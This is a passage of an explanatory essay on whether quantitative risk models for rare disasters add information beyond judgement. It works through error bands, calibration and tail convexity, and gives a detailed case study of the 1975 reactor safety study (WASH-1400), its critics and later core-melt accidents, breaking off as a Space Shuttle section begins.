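# Do quantitative risk models tell us anything new about rare disasters, or only restate a judgement?

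## What it means for a risk estimate to add information

A quantitative risk model is an explicit procedure for estimating the probability or size of a loss from data and assumptions. Engineers use such models for reactor accidents, insurers for hurricanes and banks for trading losses. The models are hardest to check on tail risk, the risk of very large losses so rare that the record holds few examples or none. Modellers usually publish an error band with the estimate, a range within which they say the true value probably lies. A typical estimate might be one chance in 10,000 a year, with an error band from one in 30,000 to one in 3,000.

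In disputes over these estimates, specialists typically calculate that a disaster is very unlikely, critics reply that the true risk is higher, and the specialists answer that the critics have no figure of their own. Some years later, a new model often replaces the old estimate with a higher one. Must a critic who calls a risk understated supply a number? And does a higher estimate make the new model better, or does it only reflect that people have grown more worried?

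### Three ways to criticise an estimate

Three critics might dispute the estimate of one in 10,000 a year in different ways. The first says it is too low, so she expects the disaster more often than the modeller does, but she doesn't say how much more often. The second says the error band is too narrow and should run from one in a million to one in 100. He need not think the central figure is wrong, and may think it is as likely to be too high as too low. The third offers a different estimate of the same quantity, say one in 1,000.

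Different evidence bears on each claim. People can compare a rival number with the record, as they can the original. They can check error bands across many estimates. If a group of modellers publishes bands that should contain the truth nine times in ten, and the truth falls outside half of them, the bands are too narrow. A claim that an estimate is merely too high or too low is much harder to test, because a century without a disaster has a probability of 99% if the annual risk is one in 10,000, and still about 90% if it is one in 1,000. The difference between these claims matters for critics like the reviewers of the American reactor safety study of 1975, who gave no number of their own.

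### The demand for an alternative

The statistician Kaiser Fung states a general version of the demand for a rival number. He argues that a serious critic of any model must produce an alternative that is provably better and keeps the useful parts of the old model. Fung was responding to a dispute between the economists Brad DeLong and Tyler Cowen over a textbook model of the economy. He dismisses five complaints: that the modeller made an assumption, made it for mathematical convenience, left something out, offended someone's intuition, or failed to make some specific prediction. Most of these apply to any model, including the critic's own. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes and answers Fung's rule in *Kaiser Fung on how not to critique models*.

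This looks too severe as a rule for science, but it has real force for anyone who has to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent a disaster that costs $10 billion. The safeguard pays for itself if the annual chance of the disaster is above one in 10,000. Anyone deciding whether to buy it has to act as though the risk is above or below that threshold, even if they refuse to estimate it. A critic who discredits the official figure without offering another therefore leaves decision-makers to rely on the discredited figure or on an unwritten guess that others can't inspect.

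One reader of Gelman's post objected to the rule, saying that a person can decline to jump off a cliff without first thinking of a better plan. Another defended it by changing the example to a person at a window with a fire right outside the door, where "what else would you do?" is a fair question.

Gelman agrees that finding a wrong assumption isn't news, since every model contains some. Unlike Fung, he thinks a critic can make progress without offering a replacement, because finding where a model disagrees with the data is a step towards a better model, even when nobody has one yet. A reader gave the classic example of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists supposed that light travelled. Nobody then knew enough to propose a substitute. Another reader suggested that one side was using "model" to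 mean a description of reality and the other a basis for policy, and that Fung's rule suits the policy sense.

That settles much of the quarrel, though learning that a model fits badly can also matter to a decision. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) recalls a finance professor who complained after a 2018 lecture that Taleb showed what was wrong but offered few substitutes. Taleb answers that nobody should give a pilot a faulty gauge, and that telling the pilot about the defect saves lives. This is a good reply when the person warned can act on the warning, as a pilot can by staying on the ground or flying by another instrument. The warning is less useful to someone who has no such option.

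Much of Taleb's advice is to look for such options. In his view, risk management means changing what one stands to lose, and good forecasts come second. His example is Morgan Stanley, which in 2007 set up a hedge against a fall in the property market. The hedge paid out on a mild decline but lost heavily on a steep one. The bank correctly expected a fall and still lost $10 billion, so a more accurate probability of "collapse" would not have saved it. But changing an exposure costs money, and deciding how much to spend still requires an estimate of the probability.

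A critic can supply less than Fung demands. To justify the $1 million safeguard, they only have to show that the risk is above one in 10,000, without saying how far above. In *How Should We Critique Research?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes a general test, that a criticism is as important as the probability that it would change a decision. Most actions can't be adjusted by small degrees the way beliefs can, so an error by a factor of two may ruin one study and make no difference to another. Gwern lists assumptions about the shape of a distribution among the flaws that often matter little, because correcting them usually changes the result only slightly. By the same test, these assumptions matter a great deal for tail risk, where a small change in the assumed curve can change a probability a thousandfold.

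### Calibration, discrimination and a uniform multiplier

Whether a higher estimate is better depends on what people want from it. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events to which a forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases in which the event happens than to cases in which it doesn't.

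Suppose an engineer estimates the chance that each of 2,000 dams will fail in the coming decade. She gives 1% to each of the 1,000 that look sound and 4% to each of the 1,000 that look doubtful, so she expects 10 failures in the first group and 40 in the second. The actual numbers are 20 and 80. Doubling every estimate would make her calibration exact, but she would be no better at telling riskier dams from safer ones, because their ranking would not change.

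A colleague who has never looked at the dams gives each one the overall average of 5%. His estimates imply 100 failures, and 100 occur, so they are perfectly calibrated, but they don't discriminate at all between the dams that fail and those that don't. His figure is a baseline, a simple estimate that a model must beat to show that it adds information. An inspector with time to visit only half the dams would do far better with the engineer's list, even uncorrected, than with the colleague's.

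Raising every estimate by the same factor can therefore improve calibration if the old figures were too low, but it changes a decision only when it moves an estimate across a threshold. The safeguard is worth buying only when the risk is above one in 10,000. A sevenfold increase from one in a million to about one in 143,000 doesn't justify buying it, but an increase from one in 50,000 to about one in 7,000 does. An agency that spends money in order of rank will spend it in the same places as before, unless it compares hazards from different models and the revision doesn't apply to all of them. If only the flood estimates rise sevenfold, for example, floods may overtake fires in the ranking.

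A single probability for a single disaster can't be ranked against anything. A model can show discrimination only if its makers divide the problem into components that may fail, stretches of coast that a storm may hit, or years of higher and lower danger.

### Why doubt about spread raises a thin tail

A risk estimate can sometimes be revised upward without new data. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, centered on zero. If its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, is 1, the chance that the quantity exceeds 4 is about 0.00003.

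An analyst who is unsure of the spread might think that 0.8 and 1.2 are equally likely. The chance of exceeding 4 is about 0.0000003 with a spread of 0.8 and about 0.0004 with a spread of 1.2. The average of the two chances is about 0.0002, nearly seven times the original figure, although the average spread is still 1. This happens because the narrower spread can remove at most the original 0.00003, while the wider one adds more than twelve times as much. Mathematicians call a curve of this kind convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average output of a convex function is at least as large as its output at the average input. Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, uses the same example on a larger scale, with a spread of 1.5 and a mark of 6, and obtains the same factor of about seven.

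The direction of the change is fairly robust. The weighted average of the figures from the narrow and wide spreads stays above the original 0.00003 unless the analyst gives the wide spread less than about a 7% chance. The size of the change depends more on the assumptions, as a few alternatives show.

| Possible spreads, equally likely | Average chance of exceeding 4 | Ratio to the first row |
|---|---|---|
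| 1 for certain | 0.00003 | 1 |
| 0.9 or 1.1 | 0.00007 | about 2 |
| 0.8 or 1.2 | 0.0002 | nearly 7 |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.002 | about 60 |

An analyst could fill in all four rows without making a new observation. The risk rises more than twenty-five-fold from the second row to the last, entirely because of a decision about how much to doubt. Someone who is unsure of the spread but reports 0.00003 has misreported their own beliefs. The averaged figure is a more accurate statement of what they know, though it adds no new knowledge.

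Doubt can also make an outcome less likely. Taleb calculates that a little doubt about the spread of a normal variable makes values between 0.66 and 2.13 standard deviations from the centre less likely, and values nearer in or farther out more likely. He takes 2.13 as the point where the tail starts. In the example with spreads of 0.8 and 1.2, the chance of exceeding 1 falls from 0.159 to 0.154, so doubt about the spread is mildly reassuring if the damage begins at such a moderate level.

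### Errors in the estimate of error

The allowance for doubt is itself an estimate, and Taleb asks why anyone should trust it. If the spread may be wrong by 10%, perhaps the 10% is wrong too, and so on. In his main version, each layer of doubt multiplies the spread by another factor. One layer turns a spread of 1 into 0.9 or 1.1. Two layers give 0.81, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.21, each with a probability of one quarter. After *n* layers there are 2ⁿ branches, each with a normal curve of its own spread, and the forecast is the average of those curves.

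Each layer multiplies the variance, the square of the standard deviation, by 1 + *a*², where *a* is the error rate. If *a* stays constant and the layers never end, the variance grows without limit, however small *a* is. Taleb concludes that a forecaster who knows nothing about these higher errors cannot justify a thin-tailed curve and should use a power law. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a level falls only as a fixed power of that level, so very large outcomes are more likely than under a thin-tailed curve.

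The effect grows quickly with distance from the centre. For an error rate of 1% and 25 layers, Taleb finds that the chance of exceeding 3 rises by about 9%, the chance of exceeding 5 nearly doubles, and the chance of exceeding 10 grows by a factor of 3,347, while the variance rises by 0.25%. Two analysts could therefore fit ordinary data equally well with either curve and disagree by a factor of thousands about the chance of exceeding 10. With an error rate of 10%, that chance grows by a factor of 3.6 × 10¹⁸.

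Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, accept that analysts may stop adding layers of error, for instance where a long track record has revealed how large the errors are. They ask analysts to declare the cut-off as a subjective choice made in advance. They also show that the layers have a much smaller effect if the errors shrink from one to the next. If the error starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth with each layer, the variance rises to only 1.23 times its original value. The fourth moment, a measure that extreme values dominate, also stays finite, at a little over three times its value for a normal distribution.

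Even in the explosive case, variance grows slowly when the errors are small. At a constant 1% error, it takes about 6,900 layers to double, and it is hard to say what the 6,900th doubt would be about. The result also depends heavily on how one specifies the doubts. If a 10% error is itself uncertain by a tenth, it lies between 9% and 11%. If each further doubt is a tenth of the one before, the spread never moves more than about 11.1% from its starting value, however many layers are added. Taleb works through this version too and calls its effect very mild. The premise that every error rate has an error can therefore lead to infinite variance or to almost no change, and no observation has established which is right.

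Taleb and Cirillo also offer a shorter version. If someone estimates a probability as exactly zero, but the estimate may be off by 1%, they argue that the probability must be at least 1%. The doubt does raise the average above zero, because a probability cannot be negative. But if the error is at most one percentage point, the probability is at most 1%. The argument therefore rules out an estimate of zero but doesn't determine the actual figure.

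Taleb is more careful when he writes about betting on rare events, a subject close to his dispute with the economist Philippe Jorion over bank risk models. He says he does not believe the event is more probable, but that extra uncertainty raises the expected payoff of betting on it, because a mistake in one direction loses less than a mistake in the other gains. This is slightly at odds with his claim that small probabilities need to be raised. The argument is probably best read as guidance on what to prepare for when uncertain, which leaves open how often the event will happen.

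Risk models can also overstate extremes. Hoffmann and Börner (2019), in *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment*, studied the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for losses above a high threshold. They tested how well an analyst can use it to estimate the 99.9% loss level, which only one outcome in a thousand exceeds. In an example with 100 observations, the true level was about 18.5, and the estimates averaged about 2.5 higher. Doubling the number of observations roughly halves the overestimate, and a fatter tail increases it. The cause is again convexity. Making the fitted tail too fat raises the estimated loss by more than making it equally too thin lowers it. The result assumes that the analyst has picked the right family of curves and that the observations are independent. An analyst who fits a bell curve to fat-tailed losses will usually underestimate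 the extremes. A critic therefore has to examine the method to know whether its estimates are likely to be too high or too low.

### How slowly outcomes decide

Years without a disaster do little to show which of two low risk estimates is right. Suppose the official annual risk of a disaster is 1%, a critic says 2%, and the critic is right. The likelihood ratio compares the two figures by dividing the probability of what happened under the critic's figure by its probability under the official one. A year with a disaster is twice as probable at 2% as at 1%, so it contributes a factor of 2. A quiet year contributes 0.98 divided by 0.99, or about 0.99, which slightly favours the official figure. If the years are independent, the factors multiply, so it takes about 68 quiet years to offset the evidence from one disaster.

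A ratio of 20 to 1 means that the whole record is twenty times as probable under the critic's figure as under the official estimate. It multiplies a person's earlier odds in favour of the critic's figure, so someone who began at 20 to 1 in favour of the official estimate would end at even odds.

To see how long this takes, add the logarithms of the yearly factors instead of multiplying the factors themselves. When the true risk is 2%, the average gain per year is

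0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039.

Dividing the target of ln 20, about 3.0, by 0.0039 gives about 765 years. One would expect about 15 disasters in that time, compared with about 8 under the official figure. The 765 years is the time the average evidence takes to reach 20 to 1. The evidence in an actual record fluctuates, and by a rough calculation it first reaches 20 to 1 after about 830 years on average.

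Estimates for rarer events take even longer to test. Distinguishing an annual risk of two in 10,000 from one in 10,000 takes about 77,500 years of observation. Observing a hundred similar installations would cut that to 775 years, if they all carry the same risk and fail independently. Large disagreements can be settled much sooner. If the true annual risk is 2% and the official figure was 0.2%, about a century is enough. If the official figure was 0.1%, a single disaster favours 2% over 0.1% by a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1.

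This gives critics their own reason to name a number. If a critic says 2% and the official estimate is 0.1%, a single event can be strong evidence for the critic's figure. If the critic says only that the risk is "higher", nobody can work out how strongly the event supports that view, because the critic gave it no probability.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on estimates revised after a disaster. Someone who thought 1% and 2% equally likely would have an average estimate of 1.5%, and one disaster would raise it to about 1.67%. If a new model the next year gives 3%, the disaster alone cannot explain the rise on those assumptions. The modellers may have considered a wider range of possibilities from the start, or learned from near misses, failed components or better physics. They may also have become more cautious.

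We can examine which of these happened in seven disputes, over reactor accidents, the Space Shuttle, bank trading losses, hurricanes, climate damage, particle colliders and expert forecasts of global catastrophe. Four questions apply to each. Where did the first number come from? Did critics say whether it was too high or too low, propose a wider error band, or propose a rival number? What drove any upward revision? What did later evidence show?

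## The reactor safety study of 1975 and its critics

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned an estimate of the danger from accidents at American nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, and engineers usually call it WASH-1400 after its document number. The study put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats, melts and can release its radioactivity, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an error band of a factor of five either side, from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000.

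The team had to calculate this probability from the failures of pumps, valves and people, because they could not get it by counting accidents. American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of only about 200 years, and none had melted.

The figure was an upward revision. *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990) gives a short history of the subject by a committee under the physicist Herbert Kouts. According to the committee, specialists before the study expected a severe accident no more than about once in a million reactor-years, but thought it might kill many people nearby. Rasmussen's team raised the estimated probability about fiftyfold and cut the expected deaths, judging that most core melts would kill nobody in the short term. For 100 plants together, they put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more at one in a million a year,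 about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many people in an American town. The higher probability came from a more detailed analysis of how a plant could fail, not from a disaster.

### From pumps and valves to a core melt

The team borrowed two kinds of diagram from the Department of Defense and NASA. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next. It branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails, and each path through the branches is an accident sequence. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the broken parts, operator errors and maintenance mistakes that could cause it.

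A fault tree joins causes with "and" and "or" gates. If either of two pumps can cool the core, cooling stops only when both fail, so an "and" gate joins the two failures. If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But suppose 5% of each pump's failures come from something that stops both together, such as a flood or a mechanic making the same mistake on each pump. Then both fail about once in 1,700 attempts, nearly six times as often. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The result is very sensitive to their share of all failures, which is hard to measure.

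*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the commission's official review of the study, gives enough figures to follow one three-step sequence of events. In this sequence, a boiling-water reactor has to shut down quickly, but its control rods, which stop the chain reaction, do not go in.

1. Something disturbs the plant and calls for a shutdown. The reviewers assume six significant disturbances, or transients, a year.
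2. The shutdown system fails. In 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, staff had found one such system out of order, during a test at an American-designed plant in Germany. That is a rate of 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a fault stays hidden for about two weeks on average, so the system is out of order for about 0.0015 × 2/52, or 0.00006, of the time.
3. A backup that automatically stops the recirculation pumps, and so weakens the chain reaction, also fails to save the core. At the plant that Rasmussen's team studied, this backup cut the calculated chance of a melt tenfold.

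Multiplying the first two steps gives about one failed shutdown in 2,900 reactor-years. If every failed shutdown would melt the core without the backup, and the backup cuts that risk tenfold, the core would melt this way about once in 29,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team had used a shutdown-failure figure four to five times lower, which would make it about once in 130,000.

Plant records can show how often transients happen, but the other inputs have little or no data behind them. The failure rate of the shutdown system rests on a single event in 659 years, which is compatible, at 90% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from a twentieth of the estimate to nearly five times the estimate. The two weeks are an assumption about testing. Nobody had seen what the core does after a failed shutdown, so that part comes entirely from engineering calculation. The full study repeated this work for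 thousands of possible paths and added up the ones that mattered.

### Where judgement set the answer

Rasmussen's team could not always fall back on even one event. They needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail in a boiling-water reactor, and knew from experience that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in every hundred takes the other rods with it, the figure is one in a million. The team treated these as a lower and an upper bound, and took the square root of their product:

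√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

Lewis and colleagues called the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think that the true value was above it by the same factor as it was below the upper bound. They pointed out that an ordinary average of the two bounds would be about one in two million, 500 times the team's answer. The choice of average therefore affected the result far more than the one measurement behind both averages.

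A similar problem arose in the analysis of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. Seven of one reactor's eleven relief valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. By then a small pump meant to drive the control rods was the only source of water for the core. The crew repaired the valves in time. To estimate how easily the fire could have ended worse, Rasmussen's team assumed that the last four valves had the same chance of failing in each hour and an average life of five and a half hours. This gave a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner than they did. Any constant failure rate gives 63% at the average life, so the figure contained no information about the valves.

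Lewis's group accepted the team's subjective probabilities for individual steps where experienced engineers knew the equipment, but wanted extra caution where nobody had any experience, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. They noted that racetrack odds are only opinions and still match the results well over the long run, because the people who set them have seen many races. They also found that the team had fitted the same type of curve to nearly all of its data, sometimes badly, and concluded that this was unlikely to change the results by more than a factor of two or three. This fits Gwern's remark that the shape of a distribution often matters little. The shape mattered more for the control rods, because the two bounds were a million times apart.

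### Certain about the band, unsure of the direction

The commission had set up the review in 1977, after members of Congress and scientists complained about the study. Its seven members, under the physicist Harold Lewis, included past critics and defenders of the study and people new to the dispute. They said they could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

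Lewis's group gave reasons why the study might have erred in either direction, but had no way to weigh them against each other. The study may have understated the risk because it treated common-cause failures inadequately and might have missed whole accident sequences. It may have overstated the risk because the team often followed regulators in choosing cautious values for uncertain quantities, and gave operators no credit for improvising, as the crew had done at Browns Ferry.

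Any source of error that the study had not acknowledged would widen its uncertainty band, whether it made the estimate too high or too low. The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. They had drawn entire distributions from a few data points, and had not carried some of the errors, including those for the control rods, through to the final result. Lewis's group said that the study's factor of five was too small, but that they could not produce a replacement in the time they had. They did suggest an upper limit for cancers that appear years after low doses of radiation. They thought that about five times the study's values, and certainly no more than ten, would cover most of the disagreement among biologists. For these cancers they could survey a range of published opinion, but nothing comparable existed for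 core melts.

The study's own revisions support the reviewers' complaint. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) records the changes between the draft of August 1974 and the final version fourteen months later. The core-melt probability fell only slightly, from six to five in 100,000, but several estimates of consequences rose by much more than the factor of three that the draft had given as their error band. Estimated average cancer deaths rose about sevenfold, early illnesses sixfold, the area needing decontamination fivefold and the area needing evacuation of residents tenfold. Most of the increase came from correcting one mistake about how long radioactive caesium stays on the ground, which the error band should have allowed for. These changes are weaker evidence about the error band on the core-melt probability.

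Lewis's group disagreed about accident sequences the study might have missed. They called an omission significant if it would at least double the total risk, and knew of none found since 1975. Some members concluded that unknown sequences could add at most a small multiple to the estimate. Others still worried that a significant omission would be found. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, doubted that applying the method to such a complex machine could make anyone highly confident that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

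That limit was about one in 100 per year. The group counted some 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial plants, and as a rule of thumb, *n* years without an event rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual rates above 3/*n*. The lower figure of one in 20,000 therefore depended on the calculation. Von Hippel offered no estimate of his own, but he objected to how confidently the study excluded rates between the two.

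### What counted as a proper objection

About 90 organisations and individuals had sent comments on the draft, totalling some 1,800 pages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed several kinds of comment that needed no response, including those that disagreed with the study without giving facts or analysis. This requirement is less strict than Fung's rule that critics must produce a better model, because a critic could meet it by showing an error.

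Lewis's group had some sympathy with it. They complained that in reactor safety a "peer comment" had come to mean anything anybody wrote, with no need for expertise, evidence of error or a better analysis, and that serious comments got lost among the rest. But they also thought part of the commission's staff had developed a siege mentality. The staff had gone on defending the control-rod calculation long after they should have given it up. The group's own review met the standard of evidence but not Fung's, because its members could show exactly where the arithmetic was arbitrary but did not know what the answer should have been.

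They considered the trees sound and wanted the commission to use them more, above all to decide which weaknesses to study and fix first. They advised against using the method for absolute probabilities unless the data were adequate and the analyst could quantify the uncertainty. Where data were poor, they thought analysts should still map the accident sequences and state the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify", except by giving bounds, which they considered useful only if not too wide.

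In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, and people on every side claimed support from the review. A few days later, in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said that nuclear power was no less safe than people had thought, but that they were less sure how safe it was. Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that one could no longer rule out that reactors were unsafe, though nobody could prove this and it might not be true. An executive from Westinghouse, which built reactors, expected the method to show in the long run that nuclear power was safer than the alternatives.

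Lewis also said on the programme that the commission seemed to have accepted all his group's recommendations. According to the Kouts committee, however, the commission in effect rejected the study and told its staff to avoid both the results and the method in regulation, although the reviewers had asked for the method to have a larger role.

### The industry's lower number

The nuclear side produced a rival, lower estimate of the risk. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded by American utilities, compared the Lewis review with its own earlier assessments. It agreed with the reviewers on most points but disagreed that the direction of the study's error was unknown. It calculated that the study's results could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, but were most likely pessimistic, with the mean 12 times too high and the error bars too small by a factor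 of 13.

EPRI therefore conceded and quantified the reviewers' main complaint. If the factor of 13 refers to the ratio between the top and bottom of the band, that ratio rises from 25 to 325, which makes the band a factor of about 18 either side. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400: Quantifying the Uncertainties*, similarly widened the study's factor of five to 20 for the probabilities of accidents that kill people soon after the release. They also thought that the study's median, the value as likely to be too high as too low, might be 12 times too high. On these figures the top of the new band is 20/12, or about 1.7, times the old median, while the top of the old band was five times the old median. A critic could therefore be right that the band was far too narrow even if the study had overstated the highest plausible probability.

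A second paper of that year, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), tests the estimate against the records of American commercial reactors, the world's reactors of the same water-cooled type, and those reactors together with the US Navy's. It concludes that the median core-melt probability could be too low by at most a factor of four, which would cap the risk at one in 5,000. An accident-free record alone could justify this cap only after about 15,000 reactor-years. In 1978 Lewis's group had counted about 300 for the largest commercial plants and 2,000 for the Navy, though they doubted that the Navy's experience was relevant. Even together, these reactor-years exclude only rates above about one in 770. The cap must therefore have depended on further assumptions, and the paper refers to an expected increase in experience.

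### A wider band around the same middle

Lewis's group said their criticism did not imply that the study's estimates were too high or too low. Whether it is also neutral in its effect on decisions depends on what stays fixed when the uncertainty band widens. The study usually used a lognormal curve, which becomes a bell curve when the logarithm of the quantity is plotted, so values five times too high and five times too low are equally far from the middle. The study reported medians, but someone who has to act on one figure needs the mean, the average weighted by probability, which is always higher than the median on a lognormal curve.

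If 90% of the probability lies within a factor of *f* on either side of the median, the spread is σ = ln(*f*)/1.645, and the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2). For a factor of five, σ is 0.98 and the mean is 1.6 times the median. For a factor of 20, σ is 1.82 and the mean is 5.25 times the median. Widening the band from a factor of five to a factor of 20 multiplies the mean by about 3.3. Doubt about the spread of a bell curve raises its tail for the same reason.

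| Median risk per reactor-year | Factor either side | Top of the band | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,400 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 1 in 240,000 | 20 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 46,000 |

The difference could change a decision. The safeguard in the earlier example was worth buying if the annual risk was above one in 10,000. The study's original mean is below that threshold, but widening the band to a factor of 20 while keeping the same median raises the mean well above it. A critic who argues only for the wider band therefore gives a reason to buy the safeguard without disputing the central estimate.

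One could also widen the band and keep the mean at one in 12,400, which lowers the median to about one in 65,000. Both versions are consistent with the phrase "neither too high nor too low". The industry's correction depends just as much on the wording. The last row of the table applies Erdmann and colleagues' two corrections to the core-melt figure. Lowering the median twelvefold and widening the band to 20 reduces the mean by a factor of only 3.7. If the mean itself is 12 times too high, as EPRI put it, the corrected mean is about one in 149,000.

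With a factor of 20, more than half of the higher mean also comes from the 5% chance that the true risk is worse than one in 1,000, which almost nobody thought likely. Experience could not rule this out in 1978, because a risk of one in 1,000 per reactor-year gives about a 74% chance of no melt in 300 reactor-years. Cutting off the curve at one in 1,000 would have removed most of the increase in the mean, but there was little evidence to justify it. Lewis advised giving bounds, but bounds alone do not determine the mean, so anyone using them still faces this problem.

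### The ranking of causes and Three Mile Island

Rasmussen's team had also ranked the ways in which a core could melt, and the ranking changed what engineers believed. Designers had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, but the team found that smaller breaks could contribute more to the risk, and that transients were among the most important starting points for a meltdown. At one of the two plants they also found an unexpected weakness in the check valves between the high-pressure cooling system and a low-pressure emergency system. If the valves failed, radioactivity could escape directly past the containment building. By 1978 operators had dealt with this weakness at the reactors where it applied, which they could do without knowing the total risk.

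In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's priorities still did not reflect the study's emphasis on transients, small leaks and human error. Six months later, all three contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened and stuck open, coolant leaked out, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the core melted, although little radioactivity reached the public.

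The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident noted that it was of the type the study had ranked most probable for a similar reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then reversed its policy and resumed using the method. The Kouts committee called the accident in effect a confirmation of the study's prediction. Rasmussen was a member of that committee, so it was hardly disinterested, but the ranking had been published four years before the accident. If regulators had acted on it, they would have focused on the right type of accident, even if the study's overall probability was wrong by a factor of ten.

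One accident is weak evidence that the study could rank dangers correctly, however, and other events count against its ranking. The study treated the risk from fires and earthquakes as a negligible part of the total, and Lewis's group were unconvinced. The draft had not quantified large electrical fires when the Browns Ferry fire broke out. The team then added them to the final version and found that they made no significant difference. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The American study had not examined that site, and dangers may rank very differently on a coast exposed to tsunamis than on an inland river. But the disaster began with an earthquake, a type of cause that the reviewers had singled out and the study had largely dismissed.

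### Near-accidents and the accident record

Near-accidents offer more data than accidents. An analyst can estimate the chance that each one would have led to a core melt, add up these chances, and divide the total by the number of reactor-years observed. The difficulty is assigning a chance to each event. Suppose the Browns Ferry fire was the only serious near-accident in 300 reactor-years. The estimated rate is one melt in 30,000 reactor-years if the fire had one chance in 100 of causing a melt, but one in 3,000 if it had one chance in ten.

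Lewis and colleagues warned that how close an event came to disaster is a poor guide to how likely disaster was. A meteorite that lands a hundred yards away is a near miss because it could as easily have landed anywhere nearby. Hundreds of cars pass within five feet of a driver on an ordinary road each day, but these are not near misses because the other drivers are steering. An analyst therefore has to know which parts of an event were a matter of luck. Without a theory of why the last four valves at Browns Ferry lasted as long as they did, an analyst cannot use the record of the fire to determine how likely a disaster was.

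Counting actual core melts avoids this problem but raises others. The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's median would imply about one core melt. Cores have melted in three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. This is a rate of about one in 6,700 per reactor-year, or three times the study's median. Counting the five reactors separately gives one in 4,000, the top of the study's original band. At 90% confidence, three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible with true rates from about one in 24,000 to one in 2,600. The record suggests a higher risk than the study's median but does not rule the median out. It does rule out the one in 1,000 at the top of the wider band, which would have produced about 20 melts.

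Each way of counting is open to objection. The three reactors at Fukushima failed because of one tsunami, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence, although a town near the plant is exposed to all of them. Chernobyl's Soviet design differed greatly from the plants in the study. Leaving out reactors of that design removes only a small share of the reactor-years and lowers the rate to about one in 10,000. Adding partial melts at small or experimental plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise it. A rate calculated just after an accident also tends to be high. Just after Three Mile Island, the American rate was one melt in a few hundred reactor-years, and it is now one in more than 4,000.

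The industry's reply concerned American plants, so the American record is the fairest test of it. A twelvefold reduction would lower the study's median risk from one melt in 20,000 reactor-years to one in 240,000. At the lower risk, the chance of at least one melt in 4,000 reactor-years was less than 2%, compared with about 18% at the original figure. The single accident therefore favours the original figure by about ten to one. This is substantial evidence against the industry's correction, though someone with strong engineering reasons for the correction could still accept it.

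None of these rates describes a reactor running today. Operators changed equipment and training after Three Mile Island, and regulators in many countries required further changes after Fukushima. Rasmussen's team had expected such improvements and warned readers not to multiply their figure by the thousand reactors that some people then expected by 2000. If the changes worked, a pooled historical average will overstate the present risk. But the accidents are the best evidence of what needed changing, and a plant can run for many decades without showing whether the changes were enough.

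## The Space Shuttle: managers' and engineers' estimates against 135 flights

Between 1981 and 2011 NASA, the American space agency, flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two vehicles with their crews. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when hot gas burned through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Columbia broke up on its way home in February 2003 because insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch and opened a hole in the heat shield. NASA's engineers had put the risk of losing a Shuttle a thousand times higher than their managers had, and accidents were frequent enough to show which estimate was closer. The reactor study allowed no such comparison, because its reviewers had no figure of their own and there had been too few core melts to test the study's estimate well.

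### Where the two estimates came from

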